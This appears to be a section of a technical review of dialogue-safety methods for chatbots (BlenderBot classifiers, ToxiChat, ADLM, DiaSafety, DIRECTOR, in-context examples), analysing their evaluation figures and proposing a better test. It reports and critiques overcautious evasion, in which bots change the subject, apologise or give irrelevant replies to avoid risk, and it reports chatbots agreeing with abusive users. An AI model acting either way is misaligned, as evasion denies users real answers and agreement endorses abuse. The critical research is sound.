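### The safe but evasive chatbot

Xu and colleagues point out that a bot could avoid offending anyone by always answering "I don't know how to respond", but it would be a poor conversation partner. They didn't have people rate such a bot, but they tested milder forms of evasion in a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters.

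In some versions, a classifier checks the user's message and the bot's draft reply. If it flags either one, the program asks whether the user wants to talk about something else and suggests a random topic, such as Cheetos. In other versions, the researchers trained BlenderBot to change the subject or give a fixed apology. They did this by replacing the replies in training examples that a classifier had flagged, so these versions need no classifier during a conversation.

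The safety test used 180 conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. Each bot wrote the next reply, and three people judged it. For the engagement test, people chatted with the bots normally. Raters then compared a conversation from each version with one from the unmodified BlenderBot and chose which speaker they would rather have a long conversation with.

| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies to provocation | Preferred over unmodified version | Subject changes in normal chat |
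|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 55.0% | – | – |
| General safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% to 55% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% to 53% | 0.3% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% to 63% | 8.0% |
| General and topic classifiers | 92.2% | 50% to 50% | 8.0% |
| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% | 46% to 54% | 0.0% |
| Trained to apologise | not rated | 40% to 60% | not reported |

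Only the topic classifier used alone and the apologising version lost by a statistically significant margin. Xu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people rated safety in hostile conversations but engagement in normal ones, where the bots rarely had a reason to be evasive. The version trained to change the subject almost never did so in normal chat, so its 46% engagement result is little evidence of how people feel when a bot does.

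The bots evaded much more often when the researchers gave them rougher conversations, taken from Reddit, to continue. The subject-changing version changed the subject in 66% of its replies, and the apologising version apologised in 50%. Nobody rated how engaging these replies were.

Xu and colleagues also infer that changing the subject is more engaging than a bland apology. But in an automatic test on friendly conversations, the apologising version used its canned reply only 1.2% of the time. Most normal chats would therefore contain no apology, so the 40% to 60% loss may have another cause. The topic classifier's results are also puzzling. The bot lost clearly when it used that classifier alone, but adding the general classifier brought its score back to 50%, although it changed the subject just as often.

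### Agreement with offensive comments

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied whether chatbots side with abusive users. Its dataset, ToxiChat, contains 2,000 Reddit threads, each extended with replies from GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Five workers labelled every comment as offensive or safe, and labelled its stance towards each earlier comment as agree, disagree or neutral.

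Reddit users expressed agreement in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. The researchers suspect that people who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply. Both models had learned this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

A list of banned words would miss most of DialoGPT's offensive replies, because only 3% of them contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data, which evidently reduced profanity more than other offensive language.

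Baheti and colleagues then tried to improve DialoGPT with DAPT, using only replies that were safe and took no side, and with attribute conditioning, using tags for the same two properties. Two people rated the replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Model | Plausible | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
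| DialoGPT with DAPT | 77.2% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT with attribute conditioning | 84.0% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive model but agreed with offensive comments most often, sometimes opening with "I know right?" A test that counted only offensive replies would have ranked it first. DAPT made replies less offensive, less likely to agree with offensive comments, and more plausible in context. So detoxification doesn't have to make conversation worse, although some of the gain in plausibility may come from extra training on conversations.

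### ADLM's results on ToxiChat

Kwak and colleagues applied ADLM to DialoGPT and trained it on ToxiChat. They lowered the suppression strength α from 4 to 1.5 for dialogue and scored the replies with classifiers from the ToxiChat study. The last column below is what remains after subtracting the two stances they report, assuming every reply received one of the three labels.

| Model | Profane | Offensive | Disagrees | Takes no stance | Agrees (remainder) |
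|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 46.8% | 64.2% | 11.6% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| Attribute conditioning | 20.4% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 52.4% | 45.0% |
| DAPT | 5.8% | 10.6% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| ADLM | 1.2% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 60.4% | 38.8% |

ADLM produced the fewest offensive replies, but its lead over DAPT is small. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each model was tested on 500 replies. If so, the classifier flagged 34 of ADLM's replies as offensive and 53 of DAPT's. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 30 if both methods were equally likely to produce offensive replies. On stance, the two methods differ by only two replies in 500.

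Kwak and colleagues report surprisingly high figures for unmodified DialoGPT, with 64.2% of its replies offensive and 46.8% profane. Baheti and colleagues found 29.6% and 5.6% for its replies to offensive threads. Kwak and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they may have used different threads, allowed longer replies or first fine-tuned the model on Reddit comments. Against the lower baseline, ADLM would reduce offensive replies by 77% instead of 89%.

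Kwak and colleagues count fewer disagreements as an improvement, which is questionable because objecting to an offensive comment may be the best reply. ADLM cut disagreement from 11.6% to 0.8%, so nearly all of its replies that took a side would have agreed with the user. It had learned to avoid offensive words and to stay out of arguments, but not to object to abuse.

The classifiers are also unreliable on this kind of text. In the ToxiChat study, the best offence classifier had an F1 score of 0.71 overall but only 0.49 on DialoGPT's replies. The best stance classifier averaged 0.53 across the three labels, and a comparison with human ratings suggested it missed many cases of agreement. ADLM's true rate of agreement could therefore be higher than 38.8%. Training and scoring with labels from the same dataset probably also favoured ADLM, DAPT and attribute conditioning over unmodified DialoGPT.

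Some of ADLM's sample replies are harmless but irrelevant, and such replies would score well on every measure in the table. In one thread about a show, a commenter called somebody a "low class" hillbilly. The DAPT model's reply added another insult, "He's just plain dumb." ADLM's reply was "They brought me some radio and updated tunes in January."

Kwak and colleagues didn't measure whether the dialogue replies were relevant or engaging. Nobody rated the replies either, because their study with 45 people covered only sentence continuations. In dialogue, they compared ADLM only with unmodified DialoGPT, DAPT and attribute conditioning, so its lead over GeDi, DExperts and PPLM on sentence continuations remains untested in conversation.

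### Replies that are unsafe only in context

Kwak and colleagues ran a second dialogue test on DiaSafety, a dataset that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*. It contains about 11,500 message-reply pairs. The replies look harmless when read alone, but some are unsafe as answers to the message. The unsafe replies fall into five categories. Workers labelled the pairs for three categories, and classifiers labelled them for the other two, unauthorised expertise and agreement with toxicity. People checked a sample of the classifiers' labels and confirmed about 92% of the sample.

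| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Offending the user | A user calls the bot a troll, and it replies "Aren't you?" |
| Ignoring a risk | A user mentions suicide, and the bot treats it as a reasonable option |
| Unauthorised expertise | A user asks about a symptom, and a general chatbot gives a medical opinion |
| Agreeing with toxicity | A user praises violence, and the bot says it would like to see more |
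| Biased opinion | A user mentions flying over Cape Verde, and the bot guesses that its people are lazy |

These categories cover much more than toxicity. Today's assistants routinely answer medical questions, so a developer may want to drop or redefine the third category. Sun and colleagues also describe a sixth category, taking sides on sensitive topics, but they left it out of the dataset because people disagree so much about which topics are sensitive.

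Ordinary toxicity classifiers do worse than random guessing here if they see only the reply. Perspective had an average F1 score of 0.41 across the safe and unsafe classes and Detoxify had 0.40, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Both scored between 0.58 and 0.59 when given the message and reply together. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained on DiaSafety reached 0.86. That score probably overstates how well it handles the two categories with automatic labels, because a new classifier can learn to imitate the classifiers that supplied those labels.

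When Sun and colleagues tested three families of chatbots, BlenderBot was the safest overall but again agreed with toxic messages too often. They suggest its training in empathy may be the reason. Larger versions weren't safer than smaller ones.

ADLM produced a smaller share of unsafe replies on DiaSafety than DialoGPT, DAPT and attribute conditioning did, both for openly unsafe replies and for those unsafe only in context. Kwak and colleagues present the result as a bar chart without exact figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They trained the models on DiaSafety and scored them with classifiers from the same study, which creates the same dependence as in the ToxiChat test. This test doesn't measure relevance either, so an off-topic remark about radio tunes would usually count as safe.

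### How DIRECTOR works

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, measured both the safety of a chatbot's replies and the quality of its ordinary conversation. DIRECTOR gives a language model a second output layer, called a classifier head. Both heads read the same hidden states. The usual head gives every token its probability of coming next, and the classifier head estimates the probability that the text would be safe with that token added. To choose a token, the program combines them:

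P_new(x_t) ∝ P_LM(x_t) × P_class(safe | x₁…x_t)^γ

GeDi uses a rule of the same form with a separate language model, and FUDGE uses a separate classifier that has to process each candidate token. DIRECTOR's classifier head scores the whole vocabulary in one pass.

Suppose the language model gives an insult a probability of 40% and a harmless word 10%, and the classifier head scores their safety at 0.3 and 0.9. Setting γ to 5, as in the safety tests, multiplies the harmless word's odds relative to the insult by 3⁵, or 243, making it about 61 times as likely.

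Training alternates between ordinary conversations, which train the language-model head, and texts labelled safe or unsafe, which train the classifier head. Both kinds of text also train the model's shared body. At each position, a labelled text provides a target only for the token that occurs there, so the classifier head gets no direct training on the alternatives. An optional loss pulls its ratings of those other tokens towards a neutral 0.5.

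### DIRECTOR's safety and conversation tests

Arora and colleagues started from a BlenderBot with 400 million weights and prompted it with hostile comments from Wikipedia discussions. A classifier judged whether each reply was safe. To check ordinary conversation, they used ConvAI2, a collection of friendly chats between crowdworkers, and measured the word overlap between the model's replies and the human ones. This overlap is also called F1, but here it doesn't measure a classifier's accuracy.

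| Method | Safe replies | Word overlap (F1) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified BlenderBot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Reranking finished replies | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR with frozen body | 77.5% | 0.157 | 0.523 |
| DIRECTOR with extra loss | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.286 |

DIRECTOR improved safety far more than reranking or FUDGE did, and word overlap hardly changed. The result also held for a 3-billion-parameter model, where the share of safe replies rose from 56.1% to 86.2% and word overlap fell from 0.156 to 0.155.

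The stable word overlap shows that DIRECTOR still handles friendly small talk about as well as before, but not whether its replies to hostile messages are good, because the two measurements come from different conversations, as they did in the BlenderBot study. Word overlap is also an imprecise measure of reply quality, since most messages have many good answers that share few words.

Some of DIRECTOR's replies to hostile messages are clearly irrelevant. One user said they would stop editing Wikipedia and that the other person didn't deserve to be an administrator. DIRECTOR answered, "Thank you for the offer, but I do not have the time", and added that it also lacked the inclination. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that its replies can be generic or less connected to the prompt, but suggest that this may be a good strategy against abuse.

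Human raters also compared DIRECTOR with the unmodified model on 150 hostile prompts. They judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe (71%), compared with 54 of the unmodified model's (36%). The classifier had labeled 90% and 61% safe on the full test, so it probably overcounted safe replies from both models, but the raters' judgments confirmed the improvement. Raters preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the unmodified model's 17 times, with 66 ties. Because they answered only one general question about which reply was better, the preference may mostly reflect safety.

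The scoring classifier was trained on the same safety datasets as DIRECTOR's head, so its scores are a less independent test of DIRECTOR. Reranking had an even bigger advantage because it used the scoring classifier to choose replies. It still reached only 74.6%, probably because its candidates came from beam search. Beam search keeps the most probable partial replies at each step, so the finished candidates often differ by only a few words. Independent samples, which worked well in the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, would have offered a wider choice.

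### Freezing the model's body

Freezing the body of the model guarantees that the language-model head's predictions don't change, but it lowered DIRECTOR's share of safe replies from 90.3% to 77.5%. Arora and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker classifier, since its single layer has to use hidden states that weren't trained for classification. In early trials, adding layers to the classifier seemed to improve its accuracy.

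This result suggests that a developer who wants to keep the base model intact should add more than one layer. ADLM also freezes the base model but adds a whole transformer block above it, so the result isn't evidence against ADLM.

The reported times may be unreliable. DIRECTOR took 39% longer per reply than the unmodified model, but the frozen version took more than twice as long, although both perform the same calculations for each token. Longer replies or other work on the machine may explain the difference. A second output layer would add about 7% to the arithmetic Llama 3.1 8B performs, roughly half of what ADLM would add. However, training the better version of DIRECTOR takes more memory because it changes all the weights.

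### Using examples of safe replies

A developer can also put example replies in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) uses a collection of about 42,000 conversations in which someone answers an unsafe message constructively. For each new message, a search program finds the ten most similar conversations and adds them to the prompt. This works with closed models too, but the longer prompt takes more time and memory to process.

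Meade and colleagues compared this method with two forms of training, fine-tuning on safe replies and their own version of DIRECTOR. They tested Meta's OPT model with 6.7 billion weights on messages from DiaSafety. They used a trained classifier to judge whether each reply fitted the message, and GPT-3.5 to compare replies from different methods for helpfulness, relevance, detail and respect.

| Method | Safe replies | Replies that fit the message | Average win rate with GPT-3.5 |
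|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified OPT | 57.8% | 88.0% | 42.9% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 77.6% | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 72.0% | 43.0% |

DIRECTOR was the safest method, but the share of its replies that fitted the message fell by 16 percentage points. The original study could have missed such a loss because it measured word overlap only in friendly chats. GPT-3.5 still rated DIRECTOR about the same as unmodified OPT, perhaps because its replies were respectful enough to make up for the loss of relevance.

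Including examples in the prompt came close to DIRECTOR on safety with almost no loss of relevance, but it made the replies more alike. Length may partly explain its high win rate. A larger OPT model wrote replies of about 31 words with examples and 22 without, and a judge that rewards detail is likely to favour the longer ones.

People then compared the 30-billion-parameter OPT model with and without the examples, on 150 messages from each of two datasets. Each cell gives the share of comparisons won with the examples, followed by the share won without them. The rest were ties.

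| Which reply is more... | ProsocialDialog | DiaSafety |
|---|---|---|
| constructive | 71% to 9% | 57% to 14% |
| engaging | 35% to 46% | 54% to 27% |
| coherent | 54% to 14% | 50% to 17% |

Meade and colleagues' conclusion that the method reduces toxicity without making replies less engaging holds for DiaSafety but not for ProsocialDialog, where raters found the unmodified model more engaging. The method should have been most likely to succeed on ProsocialDialog, because the example conversations came from that dataset.

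Engagement may be a poor measure for abusive conversations, because someone who makes a hateful remark may be more entertained by a reply that plays along than by one that objects. Asking which reply handled the situation better makes more sense for such messages.

### Longer conversations

DiaSafety contains single messages and replies, and Meade and colleagues used at most two exchanges per conversation. Longer conversations are harder to keep safe. When Xu and colleagues paid workers to provoke chatbots over 14 messages, the odds that a bot's reply was unacceptable rose by about 15% with each message, so they were about four times as high after ten more messages. The researchers think the workers were learning each bot's particular weaknesses.

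A chatbot must also stay consistent from one turn to the next. Arora and colleagues trained a separate version of DIRECTOR on examples of people and bots contradicting themselves. The share of replies without a contradiction, as measured by a classifier, rose from 77.0% to 92.1%, with no change in word overlap. They didn't train one model against both toxicity and contradiction, so it is unclear whether steering against one increases the other.

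Evidence on steering hidden states over several turns is scarce. Herbster and colleagues (2026) ran multi-turn tests on Llama 3.3 70B, a far more capable chat model than BlenderBot or DialoGPT, but they steered it away from dishonesty and dismissiveness, not toxicity. A strong compassion vector produced replies of about 1,000 tokens, which is damage that a toxicity score wouldn't reveal.

Recent studies of toxicity steering mostly score single continuations, even when they use instruction-tuned models. The results for DSAS, GAPS and SASA therefore do not show how a chat model would behave after ten turns of steering, when its context includes its own steered replies.

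### A test for a steered chatbot

A useful test would include both hostile and ordinary conversations, scored on the same criteria. The ordinary set should include harmless requests that involve abuse, such as summarising a threatening email, because an overcautious model is likely to fail on them. The developer should choose the steering strength using a separate set of conversations.

Each set needs multi-turn conversations in two forms. In the first, every version of the model answers the same fixed conversation histories, which makes the comparison exact. In the second, people talk to each version for 10 to 15 messages without knowing which one it is. Only these live conversations show how the model's steered replies affect its later ones.

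The comparison should include the unmodified model, the steered model at two or more strengths, and a simple filter that draws several replies and keeps the safest. A bot that always says it doesn't know how to respond is also a useful baseline. If raters or an automatic measure don't rank it near the bottom for quality, that evaluation can't detect evasion.

Raters should see the whole conversation and answer separate questions about each reply:

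- Does it insult or threaten anyone?
- Does it endorse something abusive that the user said?
- Does it answer the message?
- Does it contradict anything the bot said earlier?

Raters should count a polite objection to abuse as a good answer. After answering these questions, they choose between two versions of the bot without knowing which is which. In ordinary conversations, they can pick the one they would rather keep talking to, and in hostile conversations, the one that handled the user better.

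More comparisons let the test detect a smaller loss of quality. The margin of error on a 50% preference is about 8 percentage points with 150 comparisons that don't end in a tie, and about 5 points with 400. Ratings of the same pair of conversations aren't independent, so collecting more pairs is better than collecting more ratings of each pair.

The developer should report results for hostile and ordinary conversations separately, including how often the model refused, apologised or changed the subject in each. If it almost never did so in the ordinary conversations, as with the BlenderBot trained to change the subject, a good preference score there doesn't show whether users will put up with the evasion.
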